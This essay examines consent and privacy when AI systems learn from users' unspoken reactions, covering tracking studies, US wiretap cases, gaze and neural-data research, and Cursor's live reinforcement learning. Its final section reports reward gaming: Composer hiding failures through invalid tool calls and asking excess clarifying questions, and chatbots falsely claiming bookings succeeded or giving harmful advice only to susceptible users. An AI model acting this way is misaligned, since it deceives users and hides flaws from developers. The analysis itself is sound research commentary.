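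Refusing consent made almost no difference to how many sites sent email addresses to trackers. The researchers tested 7,720 sites with a consent dialog that their crawler could operate. When it visited from Frankfurt, 202 of these sites sent email addresses to trackers if it ignored the dialog, 201 if it refused everything, and 239 if it accepted everything.

Senol and colleagues argue that collecting addresses in this way for advertising or tracking usually requires consent under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). To be valid, the request would have to name the companies that receive the address, explain what they will use it for, and make clear that they get it before the visitor clicks "submit", which hardly anyone would expect. The researchers accept that a security firm might lawfully check an address without consent.

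Many website owners did not seem to know what was happening on their own pages. The researchers sent formal GDPR questions to 58 of them, and 30 replied. Several, including the project-management service Trello and the news site FiveThirtyEight, said they had been unaware of the practice and stopped it. Another company, ActiveProspect, said it records forms to prove that people have agreed to be contacted. It said it marks data from abandoned forms for deletion within 72 hours and does not share that data.

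Later work suggests the problem was wider. Fortune (2022) reported that, after the study came out, the same researchers found Meta and TikTok trackers collecting data from other companies' websites. *Tracker Installations Are Not* (2025), a study of how website owners set up such tools, found that Meta and Google recommend the least private default for collecting form data and don't address the risks. Among sites that turn on Meta's form collection, 93.5% collect phone numbers and 93.7% collect full names. Owners accepted a recommended setting, which may help explain why they are surprised by this collection.

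*Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) looked at typing in general on 15,000 sites sampled from the top million. On 38.5% of them, another company's code was set up to react to individual keystrokes. On at least 3.2%, such code sent what the crawler had typed to another company's server before anyone pressed "submit". Outside companies collected form contents by other technical means on 14.5% of the sites. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those for 2021, because the studies measured different things on different sites.

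Sending text to a company before a person submits it is sometimes harmless. Google's search box for other companies' websites sends Google each letter a person types so that it can suggest searches during that session. The person may never submit the search, but most people who see the suggestions will understand roughly how they got there. Yandex's session-replay software, by contrast, sent the contents of form fields to Yandex without giving the visitor anything in return. A rule against sending any text before it is submitted would be too broad, because it would also prohibit search suggestions.

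### Wiretap law and session replay

In the United States, people have challenged these practices under wiretap laws written for telephones, partly because these laws allow individuals to sue. Federal law permits an interception if one party to the communication consents, unless the purpose is criminal or otherwise wrongful, so a website that installs a tracker can often supply the consent itself. California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 requires the consent of everyone involved. Its section 631 prohibits tapping a line, reading or trying to learn the contents of a message in transit, using what one learns, and helping others do any of this. Munir and colleagues interpret the law as requiring consent before the recording starts, and they do not consider a general privacy notice sufficient.

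The best-known recent ruling on session replay, *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation*, arose under Pennsylvania's wiretap law. Ashley Popa looked at pet supplies on a website that used Clarity, Microsoft's session-replay software, and sued both Microsoft and the company that ran the website. On 26 August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal courts in California, upheld the dismissal of her case. It held that Popa lacked standing to sue in federal court, which requires a concrete injury. A plaintiff who shows that someone broke a privacy statute must also show a harm similar to one for which American courts have traditionally allowed people to sue, such as a highly offensive intrusion into someone's private affairs.

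Popa could not show this. Clarity had recorded at most her preferences in pet products and the name of her street, since its masking feature had hidden the house number and zip code. The judges compared this tracking to a store clerk watching which aisles are popular. They left open whether session replay could be offensive in other cases, such as when it captured sensitive medical or financial information. They did not rule that session replay is lawful. Popa lost for lack of standing, and the standing requirement she failed to meet applies only in federal courts.

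Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit*, objects to comparing session replay to a store clerk, because a clerk is unlikely to record a shopper's conversations and session replay will. The comparison fits abandoned text even less well, because a clerk can't observe what a shopper considered saying but didn't say. Someone whose deleted words were embarrassing would also have a better claim to a concrete injury than the plaintiff, Popa, had.

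The court later confirmed its decision, and another federal appeals court rejected a similar suit over the retailer GameStop's use of Clarity, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms*. On 2 October 2025, a federal judge in California relied on the Microsoft ruling to dismiss a claim against the news site Politico under California's Invasion of Privacy Act, according to Inside Privacy's *Court Applies Popa to Dismiss CIPA Pen Register Claim*. That case concerned visitors' device and browser types, which are less revealing than what they might type.

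### Whether a vendor is an eavesdropper

A company can't eavesdrop on a conversation it is part of. Suits against websites and call centres therefore often depend on whether the supplier of the recording software counts as a separate listener or as a tool of the company using the software. This matters for AI because the supplier may want the recordings as training data.

The plaintiff in *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, Misael Ambriz, called Verizon's customer service line, which used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. The software can answer callers with a virtual agent. According to Ambriz, it keeps recording and analysing the call after a human agent takes over, to help that agent. In June 2024, the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint but allowed him to amend it. The new complaint also covered calls to other companies, including Hulu and Home Depot.

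On 10 February 2025, the court refused to dismiss the amended case. Courts disagree about when a supplier counts as a third party. Some require that it actually use the communications for its own purposes, while others require only that it be able to. The judge applied the second test, following an earlier Californian decision, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, so it was enough that Google could allegedly use the calls to improve its AI models. Top Class Actions (2025) quotes the judge as saying that the court had to accept the allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling did not establish that Google had trained on anyone's call or broken the law.

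Courts continued to disagree after *Ambriz*. On 17 November 2025, a federal court in Southern California let a similar suit proceed against Invoca, whose software records customer calls and uses AI to turn them into reports and searchable transcripts. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the court acknowledged that other courts were divided over the two tests and rejected the argument that Invoca was merely an extension of the company that received the calls.

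The capability test suits the problem of consent better. A caller cannot find out whether a supplier trained on her voice, and a supplier can decide to train on old recordings long after the call. The test also gives suppliers a reason to give up the ability to reuse calls, for instance by accepting a contract that forbids it. Its weakness is that almost anyone who stores a recording could reuse it somehow, so a court that applied the test strictly might treat a supplier as an eavesdropper even if it never reused a call.

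Wiretap law would probably give Ruth little help with her deleted sentence. She typed it into the assistant's own text box, so if the developer logged it, there may have been no third party. It is also doubtful that a sentence she never sent was "in transit". She would have a stronger claim if she had typed it into a chat window on her supplier's website that sent each keystroke to an outside AI company. The words would have left her computer, and under the reasoning in *Ambriz* that company could count as an eavesdropper if it was able to train on them. She would still need to persuade a federal court that losing control of an insult she had decided not to send is a concrete injury.

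## Experiments with gaze, faces and brain signals

Researchers have also trained models on unspoken reactions, such as where people looked, how they moved the mouse and whether they frowned. In most of these experiments, the participants consented. But the trained models can then interpret the reactions of people who did not consent, so the participants' consent addresses only part of the problem.

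### Mouse and gaze as evidence of preference

Chang and colleagues tested whether the way people read a chatbot's answer shows how much they like it. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each worker picked a topic from a list, asked one or two chatbots at least three questions about it, and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In 695 of the tasks the workers saw two answers side by side, and in 641 they saw one. About every tenth of a second, the website recorded the position of the mouse pointer and used the webcam picture to estimate where the worker was looking. The workers had to rate the answers before asking another question.

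The researchers removed 24 of the 83 participants, mainly because their summaries of their conversations had too little detail to show that they had paid attention. That left 59 participants. Just 27 people did 80% of the tasks.

The researchers computed features from the recordings, such as how long a worker looked at each answer, how far into it they got, and their average gaze position at each stage. They computed the same features for the mouse, and added the lengths of the question and the answers. They then used the 50 most informative features to predict which of two answers the worker preferred, using a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The furthest point the worker reached in an answer was a useful feature, because people tend to finish answers they like.

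These preferences are hard to predict because all the chatbots gave decent answers. Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 50 features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. Accuracy was 61% when they kept every feature.

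They then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, using a variant of direct preference optimization that gives more weight to confident predictions. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from before and after training on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy of the predictions | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Text and gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
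| Text and mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Text, mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own ratings | not applicable | 0.11 |

The largest gain came from using mouse data alone, even though predictions were slightly more accurate when gaze data was included. The researchers suspect that the combined version learned some of the noise in the webcam data. Surprisingly, predicted preferences also worked better than the workers' own ratings, but the comparison was uneven because the ratings had no confidence scores, so the researchers had to use a simpler training method for them.

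The mouse was so informative largely because workers had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll through a long answer, so the pointer roughly followed their eyes. Short answers needed no scrolling, and for those the random forest relied more on gaze. This is bad for privacy because covering a webcam leaves the more useful signal available, and any website can record the pointer without asking, whereas a browser asks for permission before a website can use the camera.

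The study has several limits. When workers saw only one answer, as is usual in a chat, the model explained only about 5% of the variation in their ratings. It also needs somebody's reading behaviour as input, so it can't score an answer nobody has read, and a developer would have to show people new answers in every round of training. Human raters checked the results for only 30 prompts and one of the eight models. They preferred the version trained with mouse and gaze to the one trained on text alone, but they often disagreed with each other, and they did not check the mouse-only version that gained 0.35. Finally, the workers knew they would have to judge what they read, whereas Ruth reads a draft because she needs an email, so her mouse may behave differently.

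### Faces and disagreement

Earlier experiments used facial expressions. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) showed computer-drawn sketches to 28 people and used their webcams to measure how much they smiled or frowned. They then trained the drawing model to produce sketches that would get more smiles. When 79 people compared the new sketches with the old ones, they chose the new ones 2,843 times and the old ones 1,770 times. Smiles didn't reliably show how people felt about a particular sketch, though, because some people smiled at the idea of an AI that draws or at their own face on the screen.

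In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues had 17 people watch a simulated taxi that earned money by picking up passengers and lost it by crashing. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers could assume that a pick-up pleased them and a crash did not. A neural network learned to estimate from their faces what had just happened to the taxi. The researchers then tested the network on ten new people. In nine of those sessions, the taxi earned more by using the observer's facial reactions than it would have by driving at random.

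Cui and colleagues warned that others could misuse the method by recording people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent. Someone could use those reactions to infer people's beliefs about sensitive topics or to make the messages more persuasive.

Mohamed Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, tried to detect when people disagree with an AI system. Thirty participants looked at 154 photographs with captions, half of which contained one wrong word, and said whether they agreed with each caption while an eye tracker and a camera recorded them. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of disagreements and agreements that a model detects, so guessing scores 50%. Models using facial expressions did no better than guessing. Models using gaze scored 57% on people they had not seen before and 68% when trained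 separately for each person. The personal models had also scored only 57% until the researchers searched for the best features and time windows. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory.

They suggest that a system which detects disagreement could offer another output, ask the user for quick feedback, or save the example for retraining. At this level of accuracy, asking seems best. If the system is wrong, it wastes a moment of the user's time, and if it is right, the user can decide whether to give explicit feedback. Saving the example without asking would add many false disagreements to the training data.

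### What the volunteers agreed to

Mohamed Selim and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics board, explained the study to each participant, and had them sign a form confirming that they understood it and were taking part voluntarily. They paid participants €15 an hour and debriefed them at the end. Chang and colleagues obtained approval from an institutional review board, the American name for a committee that reviews research on people. Their workers agreed to the data collection on the website before the first task. The researchers stored gaze positions but no video, and anonymized the workers' IDs before releasing the data.

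Cui and colleagues also obtained consent, but they told participants only that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes". If people had known that the taxi would learn from their faces, they might have started making faces on purpose, as Goffman's Shetlanders did once they realised that a neighbour was watching. The researchers explained the purpose afterwards. In a laboratory, researchers can withhold the purpose for an hour and then reveal it, but an assistant that someone uses every day has no natural point for a debriefing. Once its developer has explained what it learns from, the user knows this in every later session.

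Jaques and colleagues mention neither consent nor ethics review in their short paper, although the participants could see themselves on the webcam feed.

The signed form in the disagreement study is close to ideal consent because the participants knew who was recording them, for how long and why. But ethics review mainly protects the people in a study, and much less the people the results are later used on. Under American federal rules, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the risks of the research. Chang and colleagues warn that their work might encourage companies to track users' mouse and eye movements without consent, and the 59 workers they studied could not consent on behalf of those users.

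### Predicting people who never took part

Sometimes what one person reveals lets others infer something about someone else. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz call this a privacy dependency, a term they take from Solon Barocas and Karen Levy. In their example, Peter takes a genetic test and announces on social media that he has a hereditary predisposition to heart disease. His identical twin, Carl, is furious. Carl had taken a similar test years earlier and told nobody, because he thought the result was not his alone to share.

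Inferences from one twin to the other are certain, but machine learning also allows less certain inferences between strangers. Mühlhoff's *Predictive privacy* gives the example of Facebook. A small percentage of users, still millions of people, state their sexual orientation on their profiles. The company could train a model on their data to learn which "likes" go with which orientation, then apply it to everyone else, including people who deliberately left the question blank. The minority who disclose their orientation therefore determine what the company can predict about all its users.

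Mühlhoff proposes that people have an interest in *predictive privacy*. A company violates it by predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. Even an incorrect prediction can violate it, for example when an insurer charges someone more because a model wrongly classifies her as a smoker.

Chang and colleagues' experiment has the same structure as the Facebook example. The workers supplied both their mouse movements and the ratings that showed what the movements meant. Once the model exists, a developer needs only the movements. Ruth gets little protection from never pressing the thumbs-up button, because other people have already supplied the ratings.

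There isn't much evidence about how well such models work on people they weren't trained on. The disagreement study's 57% is barely better than guessing, and the taxi experiment tested only ten new people. Chang and colleagues seem to have divided their data by comparison rather than by worker, so they probably tested the model partly on people it had already learned from. A company with millions of users might do much better than a university with 59 workers. But if personal models remain more accurate, developers will want to train them on each user's own judgements, which they can hardly collect without asking.

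What the developer predicts also matters. Ruth's preference for a short draft isn't secret and would be hard to use against her. But a developer could pair the same mouse recordings with labels for frustration, loneliness or financial trouble, which Mühlhoff lists among the things companies may want to predict.

### Whether the volunteers wronged anyone

If volunteers make everyone else more predictable, perhaps they should have refused to take part. Mühlhoff builds on writers who argue that people should not be completely free to decide what they disclose about themselves to data companies, because doing so can harm others.

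Munch and Mainz reject the idea that someone who shares her own information thereby violates other people's privacy. They hold that a duty is fair only if people can, at least in principle, find out what it requires of them. What others can infer from information depends on what else they know and how clever they are, and the person sharing it usually can't tell. Suppose Miles is worried about his brother's odd behaviour and describes it to a friend, taking care not to mention anything medical. The friend has been reading medical journals and works out what is wrong with the brother. It would be unfair to say that Miles violated his brother's privacy, because he could not have predicted that his friend would work this out.

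Munch and Mainz also argue from consistency. If Miles has to answer for whatever people infer about his brother, then his brother should presumably have to answer for anything people infer from what he shares about himself, and would lose any right to complain. But his brother can't foresee these inferences either. They conclude that people who share a fact about themselves neither wrong the others it exposes nor give up whatever right they have against inferences. Peter's case is an exception because everyone knows that identical twins have the same genes.

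This is a convincing defence of the Mechanical Turk workers, who were reading about topics they had picked from a list and could not have known what a future model would reveal about Ruth. It does not defend a developer, who knows what the model will reveal because they decide what it predicts. Munch and Mainz accept that people who exploit privacy dependencies may have a duty not to, and that the state may need to restrict the practice. They also think the owners of anonymized databases must guard against re-identification, because professionals can be expected to know the risk. They leave open whether people have a right against inferences at all, the point on which they disagree when writing separately.

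Mühlhoff wants groups and society to be able to exercise data rights that now belong to individuals, such as the right to have data deleted. He would also restrict the use of large anonymized datasets, which the GDPR leaves unregulated. Such measures could apply to a model that Ruth cannot prevent by refusing, because the developer can build it without her. But a broad restriction might also make it harder for researchers to share data, as Chang and colleagues and Mohamed Selim and colleagues both did so that others could check and extend their work.

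Ruth can't prevent other people from helping to train a model, but a developer can still ask for her consent before applying the model to her.

### The ruling against Emotiv

A 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution requires lawmakers to give special protection to people's brain activity and information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who helped initiate the amendment, then bought an Insight, a headset that measures the brain's electrical activity, from the American company Emotiv. He accepted the terms and conditions and recorded himself. He later sued Emotiv, which, according to *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* by Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, stored his recordings in its cloud but didn't let him export them without a paid account.

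Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented and could withdraw his consent at any time. It also kept data for scientific and historical research, but said these data were anonymous and therefore only statistics, which Chile's data protection law did not cover. According to Bravo (2024), the Santiago Court of Appeals rejected Girardi's claim because the risks he described were hypothetical and he had agreed to the terms.

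On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a customer who accepts the terms of a product has not thereby agreed to take part in research. Chile has a separate law on scientific research on human beings, and the consent it requires is much more demanding:

- The person must give it in advance, expressly and freely.
- They must know the purpose, benefits and risks of the research, and any alternative procedures.
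- They must know that they can refuse or withdraw at any time without a penalty.
- They must sign a record of it, and the researchers must ask again if the conditions change significantly.

The court added that a company cannot infer this consent from other agreements and still needs it after anonymizing the data. In effect, it asked Emotiv to do roughly what Mohamed Selim and colleagues did for their 30 participants. It ordered the company to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product.

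Bravo objects that the court treated a consumer gadget, comparable to a smartwatch that records its wearer's pulse, as a device for biomedical research. The health ministry and the public health institute had both said nobody needed authorization to sell it. Bravo thinks a court hearing an urgent constitutional complaint should not overrule expert agencies unless they have made an obvious mistake. This is a reasonable criticism of how the court classified the headset, but a weaker one of what the court said about consent, because Emotiv itself said it kept brain data for scientific research.

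The ruling does not settle whether a company may train AI on such data. According to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, Girardi says Emotiv used his recordings to train an algorithm without his express consent, while Emotiv points to its consent forms and lets users opt out of sharing data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the recordings, but not any model trained on them.

It is also unclear how Chilean law treats conclusions that software draws from brain activity. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that the Insight headset offers performance scores and detects facial expressions, whereas the ruling dealt mainly with stored recordings. In 2024 the public health institute concluded that the headset was not a medical device, so the institute's usual powers did not apply. A bill with more detailed rules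 had passed the Senate but was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026.

### Neural-data laws in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that collect or use brain data unfairly or deceptively. Some states have gone further, and Solove (2026) notes in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that most of them simply added neural data to the sensitive data covered by an existing law. In those states, the consent a company needs therefore depends on what the existing law requires.

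Colorado and California both took this approach in 2024, but their rules on consent differ. In Colorado, a company needs consent before it processes sensitive data. The consent must be specific, informed and given by a clear affirmative act. Accepting general terms of use is not enough, and the law expressly excludes pausing or closing a piece of content, so a developer could not argue that Ruth agreed by hesitating. California generally does not require consent in advance. It gives people the right to tell a company to limit its use of their sensitive data, but they have to find out about that use first. Neither state goes as far as the Chilean court did for research.

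California's definition of neural data also excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. A headset's measurement of Ruth's annoyance would count as neural data, but a model's inference of it from her mouse movements would not. Solove argues that protecting neural data is not enough to protect mental privacy. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues for laws based on how data is used, partly because they would protect basic research without holding it back.

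Chang and colleagues' results support rules based on use, since the ordinary mouse was more useful than the camera. Workplace monitoring supports them too. *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (CalMatters, August 2026) reported that California was moving to regulate neurotechnology, and that brain sensors paired with algorithms can predict when people will be productive and when they should take a break. An employer who tried to predict the same things from typing and mouse movements would raise much the same concern. However, rules based on use are harder to enforce. A regulator can easily see whether a product contains a brain sensor, but has to examine the company's models and records to find out what the company predicts about people.

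## Cursor and chat logs: rewards drawn from what users do next

A company that runs an AI assistant can collect people's reactions without a webcam or headset, because it already sees what users do after each answer, such as keeping the suggested code, complaining, or moving on to something else. These reactions are easy to collect but often ambiguous, and a developer who misreads them trains the model on the mistake. Misreading them is also an ethical problem, because developers usually defend learning from these reactions by saying that it improves the product.

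### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Its coding model, Composer, can read a user's files, run commands and edit code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained how the company trains Composer on users' reactions while they work:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to its users.
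2. Software in the editor records how they respond.
3. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns the responses into reward signals.
4. A training program adjusts all the model's weights.
5. Cursor runs the new version on a set of test tasks to make sure that it has not become much worse at anything.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and the cycle starts again.

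The process takes about five hours. It has to be fast because users' reactions are most useful for training the version they reacted to. Training on reactions to an older version is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The engineers call the objective "noisy" even with fresh data, and they need large batches to make progress.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster. Cursor did not publish the underlying rates, so it is hard to tell whether a user would notice the difference.

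### How Composer gamed its reward

A model games its reward when it scores well in a way that its developers did not intend. Composer did this at least twice.

The first case involved tool calls, the instructions a model issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then never counted against it. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

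In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if the engineers hadn't noticed and changed the reward. Users would have had trouble spotting the problem because asking a clarifying question looks like being careful.

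Models can also game rewards that don't come from users' reactions. Cursor reported that a later model, Composer 2.5, found unexpected ways to game its reward on synthetic tasks. But when a model trained on live reactions learns a bad habit, customers may have to put up with it until someone notices.

### Ten seconds without pressing Tab

Cursor used a similar method earlier for Tab, a feature that suggests code as people type and inserts it if they press the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with simple numbers: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

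$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only if users will accept it more than a quarter of the time. Cursor's real reward is more complicated. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, people accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the main improvement was that they saw fewer they didn't want.

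This calculation requires the developer to know when someone has rejected a suggestion. Pressing Tab is a fairly clear sign of acceptance, but rejection often has no equally clear sign. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, the editor reports a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds.

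In an invented example, an assistant suggests a whole function to 100 programmers. Forty want it, but only 20 of them press Tab in time, and the other 20 are still reading after ten seconds. Of the 60 who don't want it, 50 start typing something else, and 10 do nothing because they are thinking or away from their desks. The editor records 20 acceptances and 80 rejections. Thirty of those rejections were pauses, and the rule misclassified two-thirds of them, because 20 of the 30 programmers who paused wanted the code.

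Under the simple reward above, the function's true acceptance rate of 40% would give an average reward of 0.15. The recorded rate is 20%, which gives an average of −0.05, so training teaches the model to stop suggesting the function. Suppose programmers want a one-line suggestion only 30% of the time, but always accept it within ten seconds when they do. Its average reward is 0.05, so the model keeps making it. Because the function takes longer to read, the model drops it even though programmers want it more often.

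A missing reaction is not a definite no, as Wang and colleagues pointed out about copying. In the example, the developer could ignore the pauses, leaving 20 acceptances and 50 rejections. That is an acceptance rate of about 29%, so the model would rightly keep suggesting the function. But discarding examples is risky, as Composer's broken tool calls show. If the model can influence which examples the developer ignores, it may learn to write suggestions that keep people reading for more than ten seconds.

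RLinf had another AI model score code completions from 0 to 10, rather than testing the ten-second rule on real programmers. Training on these scores raised a small model's average from 4.5 to 6.9. This suggests that the training software works, but it is not evidence that a programmer who pauses is rejecting the completion.

### Complaints in chat logs

Conversations seem to offer clearer evidence than pauses, since users often say what is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such remarks in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from a website where visitors try out chatbots. About 30% of the conversations they read contained feedback. They then had a language model search the whole collection. When they checked the model against their own reading, it found 58% of the feedback, but only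 43% of the passages it flagged were feedback.

The researchers trained three models on the answers that users had apparently liked. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the original models had never been trained to chat, so training on almost any reasonable set of chat replies might have helped.

Liu and colleagues studied the same collection and WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. They labelled every message after the first in 109 conversations. From the fifth message on, 109 of 111 messages contained feedback, almost all of it negative. This count depends on a broad definition of feedback that includes rephrasing a request or asking for more detail. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a study of personalizing models from past conversations, notes that a follow-up may move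 a task forward rather than correct the last answer. Even with an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in these full conversations, and 61% of what it flagged was correct.

The researchers then tested whether using the content of a complaint helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write replacements for answers that users had complained about, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint together. They trained two small models on each set of replacements and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short exercises written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complicated requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

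| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench: without complaint | MT-Bench: with complaint | WildBench: without complaint | WildBench: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench but hurt in all four on WildBench. Vicuna ended up below the 26.0 it had scored on WildBench before any training. One possible explanation is that users already state exactly what they want in WildBench requests, and a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

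Liu and colleagues call the signal noisy partly because praise can be misleading too. In the LMSYS conversations, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many came from people who were trying to get a chatbot to do something harmful and praised it when it complied. A developer who rewards every "great job" would therefore reward some harmful answers.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues later objected that AI judges often overlook improvements that come from feedback. That may apply here because GPT-4 scored both tests, but its scores did show gains on MT-Bench, so this can hardly be the whole explanation. Their study also shows how much the content of a complaint matters. They planted errors in good answers and had models try to fix them. A small model succeeded 49% of the time without help, 60% when told only that something was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix the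 error. A rejected code suggestion shows at most that something was wrong, and a pause may not show even that.

A method that doesn't sort messages into praise and complaints, such as the one Kleine Buening and colleagues used, may avoid some of these errors. They report that irrelevant follow-ups had little effect, presumably because knowing that a user will next ask about the weather doesn't change how likely a recipe is.

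### Behaviour as a check on flattery

One argument for learning from behaviour is that it corrects for ratings swayed by flattery. People may give a thumbs-up to an answer because it is friendly or agrees with them. A programmer might rate a confident explanation highly and then delete the code when it doesn't run, and the deletion is better evidence of the code's quality. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that it is harder for a model to cheat real users than to cheat a benchmark. A model that cheats on a benchmark just gets a higher score, but people trying to get something done will react badly, which helps the engineers find the flaw. The engineers add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want.

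That condition often fails, because a model can learn to elicit the behaviour without satisfying the user. The Meta chatbot trained on heart reactions is an example, although a heart is closer to a rating than to ordinary behaviour. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. In the version trained most heavily on hearts, the share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tapped more hearts, but their conversations ended sooner, sometimes before they had got any help.

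In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report a worse result with simulated users. One chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about an error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. Users' behaviour would have been no better a check than their ratings, because someone who believes she has a ticket closes the window without complaining.

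In another of their experiments, only 2% of users were likely to reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves and behaved normally with everyone else. Averages like the ones Cursor published would barely reveal such a problem.

Politeness can also mislead a developer. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models every night on the day's attempts that seemed to please a simulated user. In an online shop, a separate model classified the shoppers' reactions and sometimes labelled a polite farewell as success. In one case, the assistant had bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. After learning from one to three such attempts on the first night, three of five models collapsed and mostly stopped buying anything.

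Kongsilp then had the reader first check whether the shopper had given a clear verdict. After that change, it misclassified 1% of polite complaints and farewells as successes, down from 16%. Four of five models did well for two weeks, then slowly got worse. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp does not settle on a cause for the decline.

Reading customers' reactions more accurately didn't help in a customer-service test where customers couldn't see whether the assistant had really changed their booking or order. The reader correctly recognised sincere thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted for training were failures. After training, the larger of the two models tested completed 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%. Training on the true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so misplaced thanks explain only part of the drop.

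These models were tiny and their users were simulated, and a few bad examples would matter much less among Cursor's billions of tokens. But a larger batch doesn't help if most users are mistaken in the same way. Users' behaviour is a good check on flattery only when they find out soon enough whether the answer was good. Programmers often do, because bad code tends to fail when they run it. However, Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security hole that nobody discovers for a month counts as a success.

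### Accuracy, benefit and legitimacy

If a developer justifies learning from people's reactions by the benefit to users, a weak or misread signal undermines the justification. A company that uses the ten-second rule and ends up with worse suggestions has recorded its users' hesitation without benefiting them. But a more reliable signal isn't automatically more legitimate, because it can reveal more about the person as well as improve the model more. This conflict is minor for code suggestions, since few people mind a company knowing that they disliked a function, but it is much more serious for a draft that someone deleted in order to hide it.

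Large batches average out random mistakes, such as pressing Tab by accident, but not mistakes that always affect the same people. Beginners, people reading in a second language and people who use screen readers will probably often need more than ten seconds. The developer would then record their interest as rejection and train the model away from what they want. They would have grounds to complain even if they had agreed to the training, because they presumably expected their reactions to be taken as they meant them.

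A real benefit makes the practice easier to justify because it gives the people affected a reason to accept it. Cursor's users also receive the improved model within hours, which is fairer than using their reactions to build something they will never see. But both of Cursor's measures of satisfaction are behaviour that a developer could train on. Code may stay in a project because nobody has found the bug, and someone who has given up on the assistant sends no dissatisfied follow-up. To show that users are better off, Cursor would need evidence that the model can't influence as easily, such as later bug counts or a survey of a small sample of users.

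Benefit is also a weaker justification if the developer could achieve it with less intrusion. For example, the developer could train on simulated users. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built simulators that produce private reactions and ratings as well as replies. Training an assistant on these ratings worked as well as using a separate AI judge and took less than half the computing power. Jackson and colleagues object that simulating a person always introduces errors. The simulators also learned from real conversations. Still, a developer could build one from logs that people chose to share, as WildChat's users did, instead of recording every customer. RLinf suggests limiting live training at first to users who opt in to experiments.

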